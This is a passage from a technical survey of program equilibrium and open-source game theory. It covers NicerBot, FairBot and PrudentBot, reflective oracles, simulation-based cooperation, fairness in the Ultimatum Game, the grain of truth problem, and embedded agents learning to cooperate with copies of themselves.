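If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, its probability of cooperating, so it does best by cooperating with certainty, which gets it 2. Another NicerBot does exactly this, so two NicerBots form a program equilibrium whichever reflective oracle they use. If ε is above 1/2, NicerBot cooperates so often regardless of what the opponent does that the opponent does better by defecting.

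The best-response agent is a poor submission here, because it defects against NicerBot and gives up almost a full point. A player who wants the highest payoff therefore shouldn't submit the program that chooses each action to maximise its payoff.

Whether plain matching programs are in equilibrium depends more on the oracle. Suppose it makes two of them cooperate with probability s, so that each gets 1 + s on average. If s is below 1, either player would gain by submitting a program that always cooperates, because the other program would match it and both would get 2. Two matching programs are therefore in equilibrium only if the oracle makes them cooperate with probability 1.

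Suppose the opponent submits NicerBot with probability r and a constant defector otherwise. By submitting NicerBot instead of a constant defector, a player gains 1 − 2ε if the opponent submits NicerBot and loses ε if the opponent submits the defector. NicerBot therefore has the higher expected payoff when r is greater than ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% if ε is 0.01. So a self-interested player needs only a small chance of facing NicerBot to prefer submitting it, as long as these are the only programs the opponent might submit.

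### Is NicerBot a best response to itself?

Garrabrant objected in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* that NicerBot "is not a best response to itself". His NicerBot is the variant that shifts the opponent's probability up by ε, so that p = min(1, q + ε), and his objection therefore doesn't contradict the calculation above.

An opponent who cooperates with probability 1 − ε already gets full cooperation from this shifted version. The opponent's payoff is

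1 − (1 − ε) + 2 = 2 + ε,

which is ε more than they would get by always cooperating. The shifted program gets only 2 − 2ε. As a statement about programs, then, Garrabrant's remark is true of the shifted version and false of the mixture that Taylor proposed, provided ε is at most 1/2.

An opponent can exploit the shifted version without knowing ε exactly. Defecting with probability d earns 2 + d if d is at most ε, and 2 − d + 2ε if d is larger, so any d between 0 and 2ε earns more than 2. The gain is small, but it means two shifted NicerBots are only approximately in equilibrium. The mixture removes this gain by cooperating fully only with opponents who do the same.

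The remark could also be about actions. When two NicerBots play, each faces an opponent that cooperates with certainty, so the best action is to defect for a payoff of 3. On this reading Garrabrant is right about both versions. But every program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails to take the best action, including his own ProbabilisticFairBot, so this can't be a reason to prefer that program to NicerBot. As a program, ProbabilisticFairBot passes the test, because it never cooperates more often than its opponent and so the opponent can't get more than 2.

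### Programs that can be pushed around

Armstrong's neLP, which seeks joint improvements unless its payoff falls below its security level, does much worse on this test. Suppose the opponent cooperates exactly half the time. If neLP cooperates with probability p, its payoff is 2 − p. This is never below its security level of 1, so the security clause never applies. As long as p is below 1, both players could gain if both cooperated more, so neLP keeps raising p until it cooperates almost always. The opponent then gets about 2.5 and neLP about 1.

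The opponent does best by cooperating with probability q = 1/2. If q is below 1/2, neLP stops at a cooperation probability of about p = 2q, where its own payoff is 1 and the opponent gets 1 + 3q. If q is above 1/2, neLP cooperates almost fully and the opponent gets 3 − q. The opponent's payoff therefore peaks at 2.5, when q = 1/2.

No oracle can make two neLPs a program equilibrium, because at most one of them can get 2.5, and the player who submitted the other could get about 2.5 by switching to a program that cooperates half the time. neLP is non-exploitable in Armstrong's sense because it keeps its security level, but an opponent can still take all the gains from cooperation.

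The same calculation works for the other programs. The table shows the results for the running game, ignoring small measurement errors, when the opponent knows the program and chooses the best probability of cooperating.

| Program | Opponent's best probability of cooperating | Opponent's payoff | Program's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| neLP | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Green | 2/3 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
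| Shifted NicerBot, ε = 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| NicerBot | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Yellow | Just under 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Best-response agent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy yellow agent gets the most against an opponent who adapts to it. A program that cooperated 0.6 times as often as its opponent would do even better, getting 2.4 and leaving its opponent 1.2. But if both players submit such programs, each must cooperate 0.6 times as often as the other, which is possible only if neither cooperates at all. Testing for best responses rules out programs that give too much away, but it doesn't settle how players should handle one another's greed.

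### Replacing the oracle with simulation

The funds in the example have no reflective oracle, but they could use the version of NicerBot from *Robust program equilibrium* that simulates its opponent by running the opponent's code. An opponent can't behave well only in the simulations, because its code receives the same input there as in the real game.

Retaliation deters defection only if ε is small enough, just as in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the opponent's by b. If the opponent lowers q slightly, it gains c and loses b(1 − ε) per unit of the reduction, so cooperation is the best reply when ε is at most 1 − c/b. In the running game, c is 1 and b is 2, so the limit is 1/2. Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which c is 1 and b is 3, which agrees with the formula.

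With more players, the simulations can multiply. The 2026 forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* explains that a program that simulates n opponents starts n(1 − ε) simulations on average. With two opponents and ε = 0.01, each simulation starts an average of 1.98 more, so the process may never end. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but it may be unable to tell whom to punish.

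*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows this with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 takes 3 points away, which is still more than 6. Deterring player 2 therefore also requires player 3 to defect, which lowers player 2's payoff to 5.

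So player 3 sometimes has to defect as a punishment. If player 1 simulates player 3 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 was unprovoked or was responding to player 2, and punishing the wrong one would undermine the deterrent.

The paper's solution gives each program a position in an imagined repeated game. The program reads a sequence of random numbers until it finds one below ε, and the number of entries before that one is its position, T. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates all the players at earlier positions by giving them the same sequence with numbers removed from the start. These simulations have smaller values of T, so they end after at most T layers. The program can then use the whole history to work out who defected first.

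Programs that share the random sequence can reach any payoffs the players could produce that give each player more than their minimax payoff. Without a shared sequence, no simulation-based programs can reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. The running game avoids this limit because each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from the two actions.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid nested simulations by having a program check whether its opponent is "nice", meaning that the opponent wouldn't exploit a program it expected to cooperate. The post proposes editing the opponent's code so that every simulation of the checking program returns "cooperate", and seeing whether the edited code can still defect. Running the opponent against a program that always cooperates isn't enough, because the opponent can recognise that program and treat it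 differently.

This check fails for two reasons. First, two programs that use it don't simulate each other, so the edit changes nothing and neither can approve the other. Second, some opponents pass the check and defect anyway. For example, an opponent might simulate the program it faces for one second and defect if it has no answer by then. Its edited code answers at once, but the real program may run out of time and defect.

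### Cooperation by proof

Two players who both choose FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, are also in a program equilibrium. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can get more than 2 against it, and another FairBot gets exactly 2.

A program called CIMCIC uses a simpler test, looking for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against an exact copy, the two halves of this statement are equivalent, so the proof is easy. Oesterheld shows that any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the simulation version of NicerBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium, given suitable values of ε and PrudentBot's threshold. The two funds could therefore choose different methods without consulting each other. The identical-code program defects against all four.

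Whether two copies of a program cooperate can depend on what the program tries to prove. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. This is FairBot with the two actions exchanged, although it sounds more generous. The argument from Löb's theorem that shows two FairBots cooperate therefore also shows that two copies of this program defect.

Duclaux and colleagues call this program CupodBot and determine what happens when it meets DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Their method is a transposition argument, which can run as follows if both programs have the same limit:

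1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. A proof that CupodBot cooperates therefore becomes an equally long proof that DupocBot defects.
2. If a short enough proof of this kind existed, DupocBot would find that CupodBot cooperates and would cooperate too. But there would also be a proof that DupocBot defects, and a sound proof system can't prove something false.
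3. So neither program finds a proof, and each takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their framework in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They believe this is the first such treatment of programs with limits on their proof searches.

### Removing the gain from greed

The problem of greedy programs is easier to see in the Ultimatum Game. A proposer suggests how to divide $100, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Once the offer is made, a responder who cares only about money should accept anything above zero. But a proposer who can predict this will offer almost nothing.

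A responder could instead submit a program that rejects anything below $90. If the proposer's program adapts, it offers $90. But a proposer can make the same kind of demand, and if each program requires $90 for its own player, both players get nothing. Two yellow agents fail in the same way in the running game.

Work on cooperative oracles from 2018 suggests rejecting unfair offers with a probability that depends on how unfair they are. Suppose the responder considers $50 fair. When offered a smaller amount x, it rejects with probability

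y(50 − x)/(100 − x),

where y is a number from 1 to 2 that sets how harsh the response is. The proposer's expected payoff is then

(100 − x) − y(50 − x).

If the proposer keeps one more dollar, the first term rises by 1 and the second subtracts another y. At y = 1 these changes cancel, so the proposer gains nothing by keeping more. If y is above 1, the proposer loses money by keeping more, so $50 is strictly the best offer.

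Suppose the proposer sincerely considers a 60/40 split fair and offers $40. At y = 1, the responder rejects with probability 10/60, or 1/6. The proposer expects 5/6 of $60, which is $50, and the responder expects 5/6 of $40, which is $33⅓. Their disagreement costs them $16⅔ on average, compared with the whole $100 if the responder always refused. Relative to an even split, the responder bears all of that $16⅔ loss.

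| Offer to responder | Rejected, y = 1 | Proposer / responder expect | Rejected, y = 2 | Proposer / responder expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Never | $50 / $50 | Never | $50 / $50 |
| $40 | 1/6 | $50 / $33.33 | 1/3 | $40 / $26.67 |
| $20 | 3/8 | $50 / $12.50 | 3/4 | $20 / $5 |
| $10 | 4/9 | $50 / $5.56 | 8/9 | $10 / $1.11 |

If the proposer were going to offer the $40 anyway, the responder would make more money by accepting it. But the program is worth submitting because a proposer who can predict it has no reason to make a low offer. Like NicerBot, it loses out against opponents who don't adapt.

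NicerBot already responds to greed in this way. If an opponent lowers its probability of cooperating from 1 by d, it gains d but loses 2(1 − ε)d because NicerBot cooperates less in return. The factor 2(1 − ε) corresponds to y. It is 2 for a plain matching program and falls to 1 at ε = 1/2, where the opponent gets a payoff of 2 whatever it does.

The formula doesn't determine what is fair. If we replace the 50 with 90, a proposer who offers less than $90 gets an expected $10 at y = 1, so an extortionist could use the same rule equally well. The 2018 work mentions the Nash bargaining solution as a possible standard of fairness, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

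For the $100, the Nash bargaining solution is an even split. In the running game, it is full cooperation, where the product of the players' gains over mutual defection is 1 × 1 = 1. The bargain in which one player cooperates 60% of the time gives only 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28. But nobody has found a general procedure for choosing programs that would on its own lead to this solution. Barasz and colleagues found a similar gap in their proof-based approach. In games with several good outcomes, the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the game into a bargaining problem and provide no way to solve it.

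### What should a program do with an unconditional cooperator?

Calibrated responses also don't determine how to treat a player that always cooperates. NicerBot and FairBot both cooperate with it, even though they could gain an extra point by defecting. Suppose a fraction r of opponents use NicerBot, a fraction c always cooperate and the rest always defect. If ε is negligible, a player who chooses NicerBot gets a higher average payoff than one who always defects only when r is greater than c.

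Among NicerBots, a constant cooperator also gets 2, so players have no reason to avoid submitting one. If enough players submit one, defecting becomes the better choice. PrudentBot prevents this by defecting against constant cooperators, which then get 0.

To cooperate with FairBot but defect against a constant cooperator, a program has to look beyond its own game with the opponent. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program's decision depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with a constant cooperator. It can prove that both opponents cooperate with it, so it has no basis for treating them differently. This result doesn't apply to PrudentBot, because its second test checks how the opponent acts towards a constant defector.

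Barasz and colleagues think it is right to exploit constant cooperators. They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out, which would spread the virus. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but is very unlikely to. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends in return. The example shows that a constant cooperator need not be a trusting partner, but it doesn't answer Oesterheld's earlier worry that a player may have submitted one for a strategic reason.

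### Is there a best program?

No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects only against X, so any other program would do better against that opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that this holds even among programs that decide by proving things about behaviour. If two such programs act differently against at least one such opponent, then some opponent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One of their examples, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against PrudentBot.

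They doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, and suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents a player is likely to meet. But they have no formal definition of a natural opponent. Oesterheld notes in the interview that robustness also lacks a formal definition. Researchers agree that a good program shouldn't depend on the spacing in the other program's code, but they usually prove only that their programs form a Nash equilibrium, which is also true of the fragile identical-code program.

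Tournaments suggest that people often choose programs for other reasons. Filan entered one where the programs had to be short and the organisers disqualified any that ran too long. Many entries searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that would mean "cooperate". Participants could submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. Filan realised afterwards that he should have picked one of his programs as a favourite, made his other entries cooperate with it and defect against everyone else's, and bet on the favourite. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which, he thinks, the winning program included the text that other programs searched for but defected anyway.

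Even a satisfactory program equilibrium would leave open the question of how a program should reason. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the approach avoids this question and instead requires the people who submit the programs to be rational. NicerBot follows a rule that its author worked out for one game, without calculating for itself that cooperation is beneficial. An author facing Chicken or the Ultimatum Game would have to start again, because nobody has found a single decision rule that produces a suitable program for each game.

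## Can agents learn such cooperation without being given an oracle?

In constructions that use reflective oracles, both players consult the same oracle, whose answers already reflect one particular fixed point. A reflective oracle only has to be right about programs that use it, so players with different oracles can get wrong answers about each other.

Suppose two plain matching programs play the running game using different reflective oracles. The first program's oracle predicts that both cooperate, and the second's predicts that both defect. The first program then cooperates while the second defects, so the first gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. In Chicken, two best-response drivers with different oracles could each expect the other to swerve, and crash. Two NicerBots don't have this problem, because every reflective oracle predicts that they cooperate fully.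 Sharing an oracle matters when the players' programs allow more than one fixed point.

Wyeth and colleagues call the oracle's choice a "commonly-known fixed point", but this does not explain how players would come to know it. They might do so by learning about each other through repeated play.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn by Bayes' rule. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the others might be using. After every round, the player shifts probability towards the strategies that predicted the others' moves well, then acts to maximise its expected payoff given those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in an infinitely repeated game that everyone knows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. Game theorists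 call this condition a grain of truth.

Players can cooperate in a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game. Suppose that a payoff one round later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout gives a weighted average payoff of 2. Defecting at once gives 3 in the first round and 1 afterwards, for an average of 3(1 − γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when γ is at least 1/2. But these players cooperate because defecting would bring retaliation, not because they reason alike. If they care only about the current round, γ is 0 and the only equilibrium is to defect every time, so any cooperation must then have another source.

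Priors that contain a grain of truth are hard to find, but Leike and colleagues give a small example. For each round t, the players consider a strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. They also consider the version that never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, its best reply is also one of them. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

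Adding tit for tat to the list breaks this. A patient player stuck in mutual defection may now want to cooperate again, in case its opponent is playing tit for tat and would cooperate in return. No strategy on the longer list does this. Adding the missing strategy would change the opponent's beliefs, and so its best reply, which might also be missing. A suitable list must contain the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on that same list. The grain of truth problem is to find a large list with this property, and several impossibility results rule out some combinations of desirable features.

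### How an oracle provides the beliefs

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving the players a reflective oracle. The construction has four steps:

1. Fix one reflective oracle, O. The hypotheses are all the environments that a program can generate using coin tosses and O. To one player, the game and the opponent together form an environment, so the hypotheses cover every computable opponent and many others that use O.
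2. Give every hypothesis a positive prior weight, for example a larger one for shorter programs. The player predicts by taking the weighted average of what the hypotheses predict, and a program with access to O can produce this average.
3. A program with O can also estimate the total future payoff from each action, because discounting makes the distant future negligible. One query then shows which of two actions is better, as with the best-response agent.
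4. The player's best reply to its beliefs is therefore also a program that uses O. It already appears among the hypotheses of any opponent built in the same way.

The last step fails without the oracle. Leike and colleagues write that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, so two such agents can't each include the other among their hypotheses.

The players don't need to know each other's programs, and they can start with different priors. They learn how their opponent behaves from its moves. But the construction fixes the oracle in advance for everyone, so the players don't learn it.

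Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that the earlier version, which focused on games unknown to the players, didn't fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. The 2025 paper's convergence result for known repeated games requires only that a player's beliefs give positive probability to everything that has a positive probability of happening, which is a weaker condition than positive prior weight on the true environment. The result covers equilibria in which players randomise, although Bayes' rule doesn't require them to. In Matching Pennies, for example, a player who is indifferent between heads and tails can follow the oracle's random answer.

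### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players must also learn the rules and payoffs. Leike and colleagues show this with a dogmatic prior, which makes a player nearly certain that departing from its current strategy will bring a payoff of zero forever. The player never departs, so it never finds out that it is wrong.

Suppose two such players play Matching Pennies repeatedly. The first, who wins if the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three and could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither switches, because each expects a change to be disastrous and is doing tolerably well without one. They predict each other perfectly but never reach an equilibrium.

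Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, instead of averaging over all its hypotheses. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Because it occasionally draws an unlikely hypothesis, the player sometimes tries actions that it would reject if it averaged. If the dogmatic hypothesis is false, the player eventually discovers this.

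Leike and colleagues prove that players who use Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they start without knowing its rules. More exactly, for any ε above zero, the probability that a player could gain more than ε by changing strategy approaches 0 as play continues. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they approach when there are several. It also covers only the situations that the players reach, so their strategies may still include bad responses to situations they have had no chance to learn about.

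In the running game, patient players could approach either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Players with γ close to 0 must end up defecting almost all the time, because the threat of later retaliation can't outweigh the point they lose by cooperating. Learning therefore leads these players to the same outcome as the best-response agents of Fallenstein and colleagues.

### Agents that predict their own actions

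Meulemans and colleagues change the hypotheses so that each one, called a "universe", specifies the agent's behaviour as well as its environment's. The agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, and it updates its beliefs on both what it does and what it sees. They call such agents "embedded" and use "decoupled" for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world.

Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. The players act independently within each universe. A decoupled agent expects its opponent to cooperate half the time whatever it does, so it defects.

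An embedded agent evaluates each action by what it would believe after taking it. If it cooperates, the first universe becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the probability that the opponent cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the same calculation gives 0.18. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.82 = 1.64, and defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36, so the agent cooperates. Neither player influences the other, and they don't have to be exact copies. Two agents might act alike because they come from the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution.

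Unlike an agent that knows the oracle's table of answers, this agent is uncertain which universe it is in, and therefore how it will act. That uncertainty is why its action counts as evidence. Wyeth and colleagues also describe an agent that predicts its own behaviour, but in the design they build on, beliefs about the agent's policy are separate from beliefs about its environment. Learning that it has cooperated doesn't make such an agent expect a similar opponent to cooperate.

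The calculation also relies on evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues could have combined the same universes with causal decision theory, which wouldn't count the agent's own action as evidence. They say they chose the evidential rule because it allows forms of cooperation that the causal rule doesn't, and because it suits current predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. Neither reason would persuade someone who thinks an agent shouldn't treat its own action as evidence when making a decision.

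### Learning that the opponent is a copy

The clearest test in the paper is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. They care only about the current round, so the threat of retaliation can't explain any cooperation. Each agent initially assigns probability α to its opponent being an exact copy, and the remaining probability to its opponent's policy being an independent draw from the same prior as its own. It considers only deterministic policies.

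The agent cooperates when it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. Let c be its current probability that the opponent is a copy, and x the chance that an independent opponent cooperates. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2c + 2(1 − c)x, and defecting has an expected payoff of c + (1 − c)(1 + 2x). The first exceeds the second by 2c − 1, which is positive when c is above 1/2.

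Suppose α is 0.2. Both agents begin by defecting, and because they are identical, they keep making the same move. This is evidence that they are copies. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

c = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ),

where mₖ is the prior probability that a policy would defect in all k rounds. For illustration, let a tenth of the prior go to policies that defect as long as the opponent does, and let half of the rest drop out in each round, so that mₖ = 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ.

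| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 31% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 43% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 54% | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on, since each further match makes it more likely that the other is a copy. If α were above 1/2, they would have cooperated from the start. If α were below 1/11, or about 9%, they would defect forever, because mₖ never falls below 0.1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents eventually cooperate if α exceeds m/(1 + m), where m is the limit of mₖ, and otherwise always defect.

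These agents have no reflective oracle. Each considers policies that defect for some number of rounds and then cooperate forever. The other agent does follow such a policy, so each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this small setting, agents can learn to cooperate without an oracle if they start with the right kind of prior.

The same rule determines how the agent with α = 0.2 treats other opponents, although the paper doesn't work through these cases. Against a constant defector, the agent cooperates once, in the fourth round. That mismatch proves the opponent isn't a copy, so the agent defects from then on. It loses one point in total, whereas NicerBot loses ε in every game. Against a constant cooperator, the agent defects in the first round, which produces a mismatch, so it defects forever and gets 3 each time. An agent with α above 1/2 would cooperate with the constant cooperator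 forever, mistaking it for a copy.

The cooperation is also fragile. Suppose the opponent uses the same method but starts with α = 0.3. It reaches 57% after two rounds and cooperates in the third, while the first agent is still defecting. Each concludes that the other isn't a copy, and they defect forever. This prior includes only exact copies and unrelated opponents, so a small difference in starting beliefs prevents cooperation, as a few extra spaces do in Howard's program. A prior that included near-copies might avoid this, but someone would have to specify which kinds of similarity it covers.

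### What counts as an equilibrium?

Mutual cooperation in a single round isn't a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define a new concept. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, two conditions hold:

- Each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including what its action would tell it about the others.
- Each player's beliefs give the correct probabilities for what actually happens.

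The second condition doesn't restrict beliefs about actions a player never takes. As in the evidential equilibrium from the Stanford workshop, these beliefs come from a limit of cases where every action has some small probability. If mutual defection is the only alternative to mutual cooperation in those cases, cooperating is the best response, and the players never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs.

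Other limits give other results. Suppose both players cooperate, and each believes that if it defected, the opponent would still cooperate with probability x. Defecting would then have an expected payoff of 1 + 2x, so cooperation is stable only if x is at most 1/2. Similarly, mutual defection is stable if each player believes that if it cooperated, the opponent would do the same with probability at most 1/2. Both outcomes can therefore be subjective embedded equilibria, and which one the players sustain depends on their untested beliefs.

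A stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, fixes these beliefs. All players use the same probability distribution over the ways their behaviour might be linked, for instance through kinship or because a designer makes an agent play itself. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies if the players are unrelated under this distribution, but if they are perfect copies, mutual cooperation qualifies and mutual defection doesn't. The correlated equilibria discussed earlier don't allow for such links, because a player who ignores its advice still expects the others to follow theirs.

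Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in a known repeated game eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, provided they can see all past actions, their beliefs contain a grain of truth and they assign every possible history a nonzero probability. If all the agents also make the same predictions, play approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium. The theorems don't show that either equilibrium is cooperative. If the agents each believe their policy is unrelated to the others', they behave like ordinary Bayesian players and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

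### Where would a cooperative prior come from?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that such priors are natural. By Occam's razor, an agent should favour universes with short descriptions, and describing two identical agents takes about half as much text as describing two different ones of similar complexity. They therefore expect α to be large. They also prove that a prior that favours short programs always contains some link between the agent's policy and its environment, measured by mutual information, which is how much learning one reveals about the other on average.

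However, some link between the players' policies may not be enough for cooperation. Suppose the game has a single round, the two possible policies (cooperate and defect) have equal prior probability, and the opponent is a copy of the agent with probability α. At α = 0.2, the agent defects even though the mutual information between the policies is about 0.03 bits. It cooperates only when α is above 1/2, where the mutual information exceeds 0.19 bits.

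A prior that favours short descriptions also gives substantial weight to always defecting, which is one of the shortest policies to describe. That weight raises m, and with it the α that agents need to cooperate. The argument from Occam's razor is a reason to take copies seriously, but it doesn't show that α is high enough.

To go beyond small examples, the agents need beliefs that cover all computable universes and also universes that contain agents like themselves. The usual prior over computable universes isn't enough, because an ideal agent that uses it isn't computable in the required sense and so falls outside its own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter showing that a similar agent fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences for this reason.

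Both proposed solutions use an oracle. The first extends reflective oracles to embedded agents. The second introduces the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the predictions of one particular average over universes, including universes that contain agents consulting the same inductor. It handles non-halting programs more naturally than a reflective oracle does, because it leaves them out of its predictions instead of assigning them an arbitrary output. But every agent that uses it must have the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, which rules out planning over an unlimited future. The agents are therefore still assumed to share a fixed point, and in one respect the assumption is stronger than before, since reflective oracles allow agents with different priors.

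Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead use predictions of their own later behaviour to judge what happens after that. The proof that they converge requires that an unusual action doesn't make those predictions a much worse guide to the best possible payoff, and the paper shows that this condition fails for the broad prior over programs. The proof works without the condition if the agents look further and further ahead over time. All of these results are theoretical, supported by worked examples but not by experiments with trained agents.

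### Can agents explore and still cooperate?

Embedded and decoupled agents differ less when they don't know the game. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent that assigns prior probability α to an environment that copies whatever the agent does. This agent cooperates with its twin under the same condition on α as the embedded agent. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes its twin's, but because the two agents are identical, their moves never contradict this belief.

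Players can now also have wrong beliefs about payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this general setting, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Even a player that cooperates with a constant defector and gets 0 forever can be in equilibrium, if it believes that defecting would be no better. Subjective embedded equilibrium therefore rules out almost nothing unless the players' beliefs are restricted. The stricter embedded equilibrium still differs from Nash equilibrium here, but the learning theorem no longer guarantees that agents reach it.

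The obvious remedy is exploration, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents. But exploration may remove the evidence that supports cooperation. Suppose two copies have learned to cooperate, and each draws its hypotheses separately. Eventually, one will draw the hypothesis that its opponent is unrelated, and will therefore defect while the other cooperates. In the example with deterministic policies, that single mismatch would convince both that they aren't copies.

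Leike and colleagues' convergence theorem supports the same conclusion. The players' hypotheses include an environment that copies the agent, yet impatient players who use Thompson sampling must still end up defecting, because they eventually discover that changing their own move doesn't change the opponent's. An embedded agent that tests its beliefs just as thoroughly could make the same discovery. Exploring in step would again protect cooperation between two copies, but they would need a shared source of randomness.
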